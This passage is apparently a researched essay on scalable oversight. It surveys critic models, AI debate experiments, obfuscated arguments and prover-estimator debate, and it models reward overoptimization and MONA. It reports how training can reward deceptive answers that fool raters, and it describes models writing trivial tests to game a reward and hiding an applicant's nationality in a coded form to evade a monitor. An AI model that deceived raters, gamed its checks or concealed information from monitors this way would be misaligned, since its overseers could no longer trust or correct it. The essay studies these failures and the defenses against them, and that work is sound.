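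A critic probably makes raters harder to exploit when they can check each objection quickly, as with short programs and summaries, and the developer keeps updating the critic. The best evidence is from Kenton and colleagues' training runs, although the judge there was an AI model. A critic probably makes raters easier to exploit when it is fixed, comes from the same model as the policy, and is used by hurried raters who take a lack of objections as approval. It can also do so at the very start of training if it raises many false alarms and raters believe them.

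## Does it help to have two models argue opposite sides?

A critic that bluffs can fool a rater because no other model is rewarded for exposing the bluff. In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a person judges which side is right. Each model earns reward only for winning, so it gains by pointing out the other's errors.

In most experiments, people judge better after a debate than after hearing one model argue one side. The gains are largest when the debaters can quote evidence that the judge can't otherwise see, but raters are rarely in that situation. No published experiment appears to have used human judges to test whether debate works better than a plain critique.

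### How a debate is supposed to favor the truth

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the game in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI. Two models see a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which model said the most true and useful things. In one example, the models debate where to go on vacation. One says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might never have thought of the passport, but she can evaluate the last statement.

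Because each model has a reason to raise its strongest objection, the judge follows a single line of argument instead of weighing every consideration. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes. One model states how many primes there are below about a billion, which the judge can't check, and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. Its opponent names the half in which the count is wrong, and they repeat the process on that half. After 30 rounds a single number is left, and the judge can check whether it is prime. In theory, a judge capable only of quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE this way. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger than NP.

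Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is false, debate would train models to lie better. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show where the claim holds, and they worry that a judge who already believes something false might keep believing it whatever the argument.

### When the judge can read the text

In two experiments from 2022, the judge could consult the passage. In the reading experiment by Parrish and colleagues that had 194 judges, quotations helped but arguments did not. The arguments may have failed because the writers worked independently, so neither responded to the other's argument.

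Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, hired ten writers to rebut the existing arguments. The best 16 of an initial 32 judges had up to five minutes per judgment. They were right 74.8% of the time with only the passage and some quotations, 72.8% with the opening arguments, and 72.2% with the rebuttals as well. The differences weren't statistically significant. Arguments also made no reliable difference when the researchers changed the scoring to discourage guessing.

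### When only the debaters have read the story

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used similar questions but hid the story from the judge, who saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations that the software verified as genuine. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. In the control condition, called consultancy, the judge questioned one person, the consultant, who argued for a single answer and had to defend the wrong one half the time. The researchers meant this as a worst case of training on human ratings, in which the rater hears from a single expert who can't be trusted.

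Judges picked the correct answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). Dishonest consultants fooled them 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they never got the consultant to reveal the key evidence, which an opponent could have quoted. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the team added the consultancies partway through and the group of debaters changed over time.

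With GPT-4 as the debater, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, partly because GPT-4 was bad at lying. They were right more often when the GPT-4 consultant was dishonest (87%) than when it was honest (74%).

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters. They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the one a model rated most persuasive. They trained 30 people as judges and kept 21, based on how much the judges agreed with each other and how well they explained their choices. Across 953 judgments in the test phase, judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy, and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Judges who could ask the debaters questions were no more accurate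 than those who only read the transcript.

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were, using AI judges. Judges became more accurate when both debaters were more persuasive, because the side defending the correct answer gained more from the extra skill. They became less accurate when consultants, who argue without an opponent, were more persuasive. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), true claims had a smaller advantage over false ones when a language model did the persuading than when a person did, which is another reason to doubt that persuasion without an opponent favors the truth.

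### Contested claims and unfamiliar science

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people have opinions to defend, as they don't with an unfamiliar story. The study recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views and half with skeptical ones, and collected 448 sessions of each kind. The advisers were GPT-4o models with access to reference sources.

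In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters. The debaters knew more than the judges about ten topics, such as supersonic aircraft, but had no hidden text. The study had 507 participants across five conditions, and each judge saw one session. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic.

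| Share of correct judgments | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, all judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Judges with mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Judges with skeptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

On the COVID-19 claims, debate beat consultancy by ten points overall, but the five-point difference among skeptical judges could be due to chance (p = 0.2). Consultants did much of their harm by talking judges out of correct answers. When a judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, the judge ended with the right answer only 49% of the time.

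Carro and colleagues' debate group gained 16 points, but it started well below the 50% expected from guessing and finished less than eight points above it. The percentages imply about 90 judges in the debate condition and 80 in the consultancy condition. The two groups finished nine points apart, with a margin of error of about 15 points, so this difference doesn't show that debate beats consultancy. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy after a debate to 65.3%. Discussing the debate with other judges didn't improve accuracy.

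If each debate verdict rewarded the winning side, the strength of the training signal would vary widely across these results. By the earlier measure, 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, it would be 0.76 for Khan and colleagues' judges, 0.68 for Michael and colleagues', 0.40 on the COVID-19 claims, and 0.15 on Carro and colleagues' topics.

### Why hidden evidence flatters debate

The two highest figures come from tasks in which the debaters had read a story that the judge hadn't. The judge starts out close to guessing, so almost any true information helps her. A quotation can also often settle a disagreement about a story, and software can check it against the text. Khan and colleagues say that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. By contrast, a rater usually has the whole answer in front of her and lacks the time or skill to find its flaw.

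Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate with AI judges on nine tasks. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. On questions about an article, it also beat letting the judge answer alone when only the debaters could read the article, but not when the judge could read it too. In mathematics, science and logic, where the judge and debaters had the same information, debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone.

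Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline, because a model that must defend the wrong answer half the time is less reliable than most models developers train. They also let the consultant choose its side, which is closer to ordinary use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in effect judging a consultancy. The AI judges found the consultant equally convincing whether it chose the right or the wrong answer. In debates, they rejected many more of the wrong choices but accepted slightly fewer of the right ones.

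Judging an AI agent's transcript that is too long to read is one kind of rating work that does resemble the hidden-story task. Michael and colleagues' judges saw an average of only 3.5% of the story. Two models that argue opposite sides and quote from a 65,000-token transcript might help a rater in the same way, though nobody seems to have tested this.

A plain critique gives the rater only the objections, while a debate lets the other side reply. The reply should expose invented objections, but debate takes longer. Rahman and colleagues' sessions averaged about 11 minutes, more than twice what the Google fact-checker gets per task. The usual format also needs a second answer to defend, which a multiple-choice question supplies but a financial memo doesn't.

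Evidence from training suggests that rewarding models for winning debates may matter more than having them respond to each other. Kenton and colleagues call their 2026 training method debate, but the judge read a solution and a critique of it, much as a rater would with a critic. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained some models to win debates and others to persuade a judge as consultants, with no opponent. In one test, AI judges read one argument for each side and no rebuttals, whichever kind of model wrote them. The judges were more accurate when the arguments came from the models trained to win debates.

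### Errors that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debate with human judges and debaters and changed the rules to block several tricks, such as using an ambiguous word and choosing its meaning later. They had no fix for one trick, the "obfuscated argument", in which a dishonest debater builds an argument containing a fatal error that is very hard to find.

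Suppose a number is the product of two different 1,000-digit primes, and a dishonest model claims that the number is prime. It splits the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into 1,000 ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Exactly one of these 1,000 claims is false. The opponent can detect that there is a false claim by using a quick test that shows whether a number is prime without finding its factors. But it can't identify which claim is false, because that would help it factor the number, which is practically impossible. Here the opponent could present the quick test instead, but most subjects have no such test.

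If the judge accepts an argument whenever the opponent can't name the faulty step, the false claim almost always wins, because an opponent that guesses has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the faulty range. If the judge rejects every such argument, true claims lose too, because a model defending a genuine prime could offer the same 1,000 ranges.

The prime-counting game avoids this problem only because Irving and colleagues assume players with unlimited computing power, who always know which half contains the error. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents rules under which the honest side needs only a realistic amount of computing, even if the dishonest side uses far more. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation that is short for an AI can become impossibly long when written out in steps a person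 can judge. The debaters then have to break it into smaller problems and examine only some of them, which makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

The later experiments with human judges provide little evidence about this danger. Khan and colleagues limited a whole transcript to 900 words, which leaves little room to hide an error among hundreds of steps. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies. Obfuscated arguments also threaten plans to rely on debate for safety. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) lists four claims that such a plan needs, including that a system that does well in debates is mostly honest.

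### Estimating errors instead of finding them

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes the opponent's job. One model, the prover, still breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true, instead of having to name the false one. The prover then has to show where those probabilities are wrong.

In the example, the estimator can give each range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. The prover can't improve on these estimates because it doesn't know which range is the exception. Over 1,000 ranges, a 0.1% chance of error in each adds up to one expected error, so the estimator can maintain that the whole claim is false without finding the factor.

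The guarantee assumes that true claims are stable, meaning that the honest prover has an argument for them whose conclusion doesn't flip when the probabilities of its steps shift slightly. Suppose a true conclusion depends on 100 independent steps all being right. If the estimator gives each step a 99% chance, the conclusion gets only a 37% chance of being true, but at 99.9% per step it gets 90%. The verdict therefore depends on a difference of less than one percentage point per step, and both models may be unable to justify a difference that small. With ten steps, the same shift only moves the conclusion from 90% to 99%.

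The new rules therefore make it harder to win with a long false argument, but a true claim can lose if its only known argument is long and fragile. The proof doesn't show how often models could find a less fragile argument for a research finding or a large program.

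## Do stronger raters remove the exploit or only raise its cost?

Extra time, expertise, critiques and debates can all help raters catch more flaws, but no experiment has shown that any of them catches every kind. Stronger raters therefore usually just make exploits harder to find, so training has to search longer or move further from the starting model before it produces outputs that fool them. They remove an exploit only if answers that use it earn less approval than honest work. This is fairly easy to achieve on tasks the model often solves and much harder on difficult ones.

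### Two standards

Quality engineers try to make errors rarer, while security engineers try to leave no hole that a determined attacker could find. A commenter on the forum post *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, who had seen the fraud departments of large companies through a consulting job, said they mostly work like quality engineers. The companies accept a yearly loss to fraud because it is a tiny fraction of their costs, and they skip the elaborate precautions that security experts would like. They think a loss 100 times larger, which would ruin them, is unlikely.

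Their policy makes sense as long as the number and skill of fraudsters stay about the same. Eliezer Yudkowsky explains why security is different in a fictional dialogue, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit he co-founded. Suppose a program accepts a kilobyte of input, and 10^100 of the roughly 10^2400 possible inputs make it misbehave. Random inputs would never hit one of these, even at a billion per second until the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program might find one. The dialogue's security expert adds that the search matters more than the attacker's intelligence. The program is in danger because something is selecting for inputs that break it.

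Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, rejects the comparison between AI training and computer security in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. A security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt. Pope argues that a method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time is close to a full solution, because the training algorithm doesn't adapt to defeat it.

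This argument applies less well to ratings than to the methods Pope had in mind. The training algorithm stays the same, but it produces more of whatever raters approve, so the outputs change. In the prime-checker example, the detection rate fell from 67% to zero without anyone trying to fool the rater. Pope advises developers to avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions, but concedes that this isn't easy when they don't know exactly what a learned reward function rewards.

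Ben Pace's *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* gives an example of how better checking can fail. Prison staff send inmates to work in office blocks, then start watching block 17 and punish any tunneling there. The inmates dig in block 18 instead. A commenter replies that nothing is working hard against the detector while an AI is still in training. He thinks developers need very low failure rates, because a random failure could produce an adversary, but don't need a detector that can withstand one.

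*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) considers a score that differs from true quality by at most ε for every policy that training could reach. The policy with the highest score is then at most 2ε worse than the best available policy, so if ε is 0.05, the loss is at most 0.10. A rater's high accuracy on a test set provides no such limit, because the error may be much larger on the outputs that training finds.

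### When a deceptive answer pays

Training reinforces whichever strategy earns more approval on average. Suppose a model can either attempt a task honestly or write an answer that is wrong but made to look right. An honest attempt succeeds with probability s. Raters approve 90% of correct answers and catch 70% of honest mistakes, so they approve an honest attempt with probability

0.9s + 0.3(1 − s) = 0.3 + 0.6s

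If raters catch the deceptive answer with probability D, it earns approval with probability 1 − D. It therefore pays whenever

D < 0.7 − 0.6s

| Chance that an honest attempt succeeds | Detection rate needed if raters catch 70% of honest mistakes | Detection rate needed if raters catch 90% of honest mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 16% | 18% |
| 50% | 40% | 50% |
| 10% | 64% | 82% |

As tasks get harder, raters need to catch a larger share of wrong answers to make deception unprofitable, but they probably catch a smaller share because the work is also harder to judge. In Wen and colleagues' study, programmers caught about 70% of wrong programs before the model was trained on human feedback and 52% afterwards. If raters approved 90% of correct programs and caught 70% of honest failures, catching 52% of deceptive programs would be enough only on tasks where honest attempts succeed at least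 30% of the time.

The right-hand column shows how strengthening raters can backfire. If raters get better at catching honest mistakes but no better at catching deceptive answers, deception becomes relatively more rewarding, because honest attempts get less reward. A critique model trained on ordinary bugs could have this effect. Raters would approve fewer wrong answers at first, but training would push harder toward the wrong answers they still approve.

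A developer can also lower the detection threshold by changing the rewards. If answers that raters recognize as deceptive score −1 instead of 0, the threshold at a 10% success rate falls from 64% to 32%. This only works if raters can tell deception from honest error. If they give −1 to everything they reject, the threshold goes back to 64%.

Partial credit for admitting failure also helps. If a model can tell when it has failed, and raters give half credit for saying so, the detection rate needed at a 10% success rate falls from 64% to 46%. But half credit also rewards giving up on any task where an attempt would succeed less than a third of the time.

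### How training multiplies a rare flaw

Deceptive answers may be very rare before training, so the speed at which training multiplies them matters too. Under the objective described at the start, which subtracts a penalty for straying from the starting model, the best possible policy gives each output a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^(reward / penalty weight)

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this formula as an idealized model of reinforcement learning. With a penalty weight of 0.1, each extra 0.1 of reward multiplies an output's probability relative to other outputs by about 2.7.

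Suppose raters can't see the flaws in 1% of flawed outputs and always approve them, but approve the other 99% only 20% of the time. If training weights each output by e^(10 × approval rate), the first group gets a total weight of 0.01 × e^10, or about 220, and the second gets 0.99 × e^2, or about 7.3. After training, outputs whose flaws raters can't see make up about 97% of the flawed outputs.

That figure describes which flaws remain but not how many, which also depends on the correct outputs. In the next table, half of all outputs are correct before training, and raters approve 90% of those.

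| Penalty weight | Flawed outputs, as a share of all outputs | Invisible ones, as a share of flawed outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 2.7% | 97% |
| 0.05 | 6.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.02 | 60% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 99.5% | Over 99.9% |

At a penalty weight of 0.1, training cuts the flaw rate from 50% to 2.7%, and almost all the remaining flaws are ones that raters can't see. With a weaker penalty, answers with these invisible flaws become more common until they replace the correct ones.

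Answers with invisible flaws spread because raters approve them 100% of the time, compared with 90% for correct answers. If raters approved both equally often, there would still be one invisibly flawed answer for every 100 correct ones, however weak the penalty. If raters caught even 15% of the flawed answers, and so approved only 85%, stronger optimization would make them rarer. Raters can therefore remove an exploit without catching every instance, as long as they catch enough that it earns less reward on average than correct work.

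If stronger raters make the exploit a hundred times rarer but don't remove it, that only lets the developer halve the penalty weight. When raters can't detect 1% of flawed outputs, those outputs become as common as correct answers at a penalty weight of about 0.022. If stronger raters cut that share to 0.01%, this happens at about 0.011.

The formula assumes perfect optimization, whereas training reinforces only the outputs it samples. If a training run draws a million outputs, an exploit that appears once in 10 billion will almost certainly never come up, so it is effectively removed. But an exploit can develop in stages. If a slightly misleading answer earns slightly more approval, training makes such answers common, and more misleading versions then become more likely to be sampled.

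The table is also optimistic for hard tasks because it assumes the model can write correct answers more often. A model that doesn't know how to solve a problem can't do that, but it can still learn habits, such as a confident tone, that raise its ratings on many problems at once.

### What happens when optimization goes too far

Experiments show the same rise and fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. When they optimized policies against a small model, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and later fell.

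One way to optimize is to draw n answers and keep the one that the small model scores highest. For this method, the large model's score followed the formula

d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. α sets how quickly the score rises at first, and β how quickly the losses from exploiting the small model build up. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and is back to zero when d is 5. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully at n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar formula, with β log d in place of βd.

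Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the losses, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly did better than chance. The penalty for straying from the starting policy had about the same effect as stopping training early, and it didn't raise the large model's score at any given distance from that policy. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

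*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences, so dropping the separate reward model doesn't remove the problem. Correcting for length, which such training often exploits, didn't remove it either and may have made it worse.

Aouad and colleagues measured how much more rating data helps. A 70-billion-parameter reward model played the raters, and the researchers trained smaller ones on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly as

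√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is how far the policy may move from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. In the pure form of this law, 500 times as many comparisons raise the achievable gain by only about 40%. Each doubling of the data justifies adding only about 0.7 to K, and a developer who allows much more than that risks over-optimizing. The curve also fit, slightly less closely, when chance had flipped a third of the labels.

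In all these experiments, a stand-in for the raters defined what counted as good. The experiments therefore measure how optimization exploits the gap between a reward model and the raters, but not the gap between the raters and the truth. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation and give the example of labelers who choose options that only appear to match what they want. Their models were also too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and they warn that the trends may not hold for models that can.

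### Updating the ratings during training

Developers can also collect new ratings on the policy's latest outputs and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. If a policy covers the same total distance d in k rounds instead of one, its score rises by

β × d × log k

Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so going from four rounds to eight helps only as much as going from one to two. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the rounds become very short.

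*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter policy, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model simulating the raters. Over-optimization shrank from round to round, but for most methods the gains diminished after the third. Training the reward model on the preferences from all rounds worked much better than using only those from the latest round. A small amount of over-optimization remained after four rounds in every design tested.

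The same simulated rater labeled every round, so new labels could correct the reward model where its scores differed from the rater's judgments, but could not correct the rater's own mistakes. Collecting new labels therefore helps against hidden flaws only if the raters have learned something since the last round, for instance from an expert panel.

### Measures that close an exploit

The expert in Yudkowsky's dialogue prefers defenses that make an assumption unnecessary. An ordinary programmer might hide a password file in a special part of the disk, which works only if nobody can read that part. The expert instead stores a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that the computer can use to check what a user types but can't turn back into the password. An attacker who reads the file then gains little. Similarly, some training methods don't depend on raters noticing the flaw.

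If reward depends only on whether a program passes tests, confident comments in the code don't raise it. A formal proof can show that a program meets its specification on every possible input, and a checking program accepts the proof only if every step follows. But the proof covers only what the specification states. If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. A developer who relies only on these checks also gives up training on work that can't be checked this way, such as legal advice.

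**Limiting optimization.** In the earlier table, a developer who stopped at a penalty weight of 0.1 would have avoided the later takeover. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable AI that pursues a fixed goal tends to cause catastrophe, while simple or random behavior is safe. Constraining the AI's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still yields valuable results.

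However, the right amount of training is difficult to find. The true score peaks while the measured score is still rising, so the developer needs a better measure of quality than the raters provide, at least on a sample. A limit also prevents any real improvement that further training would have brought, and it doesn't remove the invisible flaws already in the model.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents a Google DeepMind method that addresses exploits that take several steps to set up by rewarding only steps that a person understands. In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for valid tests, but their thoroughness was not scored. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model wrote valid tests that all had the same correct output, so almost trivial code could pass.

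Suppose, as an invented example, that any valid set of tests earns 1 point and code that passes its tests earns another. If the code passes 60% of the time with thorough tests and always with trivial ones, trivial tests earn 2 points in total and thorough tests earn 1.6 on average.

MONA trains each step only on its own reward plus an overseer's judgment, made without seeing the results, of how useful the step will be later. An easy pass in the second step no longer rewards the trivial tests written in the first, so the model gains nothing by writing them unless the overseer approves of them. An overseer who can't tell trivial tests from other tests will score them alike, so the model has no incentive to prefer the trivial ones.

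In the experiment, the model trained with MONA scored lower on tests it had written itself but much higher on other tests. Two other experiments, one on loan decisions and one in a simple grid world, also compared MONA with ordinary training. In the loan task, a monitor looked for mentions of an applicant's nationality, and ordinary training led the model to pass on the nationality in a hidden code.

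Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained with MONA would not learn a strategy unless its overseer saw the point of it. That could rule out moves like the one AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which top players took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. Because of this drawback, the researchers didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose potential for harm they considered limited. Multi-step exploits can also return if the overseer's approval depends on how a step turned out.

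MONA doesn't address exploits that need only one step, such as an answer that flatters the user or contains a hidden flaw. It also gives the model an incentive to persuade the overseer that a step is useful. MONA should therefore help with long tasks by AI agents, but it would still have rewarded the misleading answers in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

Yudkowsky suggests that an AI system should wait for an operator to say "yes" instead of relying on the operator to say "no" in time. Most raters do the opposite and approve an answer unless they find a problem. If they approved only answers they had confirmed, they might, for example, approve 50% of correct outputs and 10% of those with hidden flaws. Stronger optimization would then favor correct outputs, but raters would reject good work they couldn't confirm and spend more time on each rating. Training would also favor answers that are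 easy to confirm, which may be simpler or less ambitious than what the user needs.

### Layers of imperfect checks

None of these measures covers everything that raters judge, so a developer might combine several weak ones. If three independent checks each miss 30% of flaws, only 2.7% get past all three. The combination may not need to be perfect, because honest work only has to earn more reward on average than deception. Three independent checks that each catch only 20% of deceptive answers together catch 49%. In the earlier example, that is enough when honest attempts succeed half the time, provided the checks don't also catch more honest mistakes.

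Yudkowsky's dialogue warns against counting checks this way. A programmer might encrypt a password file, hide the key, encrypt that key with another hidden elsewhere, and continue until there are seven keys. An attacker who has found two of them has probably found a way to read the whole disk, so the other five add little. An intern at the US National Security Agency might take an afternoon to break twenty amateur codes applied in sequence. The dialogue's expert still wants additional defenses, but only as backup for a primary defense that should hold on its own.

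Checks on raters' work can fail together for a similar reason. Gold questions, rubrics and the planted bugs used to train a critic all come from people's lists of known flaws. Suppose 5% of flaws are of a kind on nobody's list, and every check misses them. If each check also independently misses 30% of the listed flaws, three checks let through 7.6% of all flaws and six let through 5.1%, nearly all of them unlisted. Training will then make the unlisted kind more common, as in the calculation of rare flaws.

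A new check helps more if it uses information that the other checks don't. Software that compares a quotation with its source can catch a plausible invented quotation that gets past the raters, rubric and critic. Running a program can expose a bug that nobody reading the code would suspect.

A developer can also estimate how much the checks' failures overlap by tuning them without examples of one known kind of flaw, such as outdated citations. If every check then misses that kind, they will probably also fail together on flaws that nobody has thought of. Like critique models, each extra check also gives the model being trained something new to exploit.
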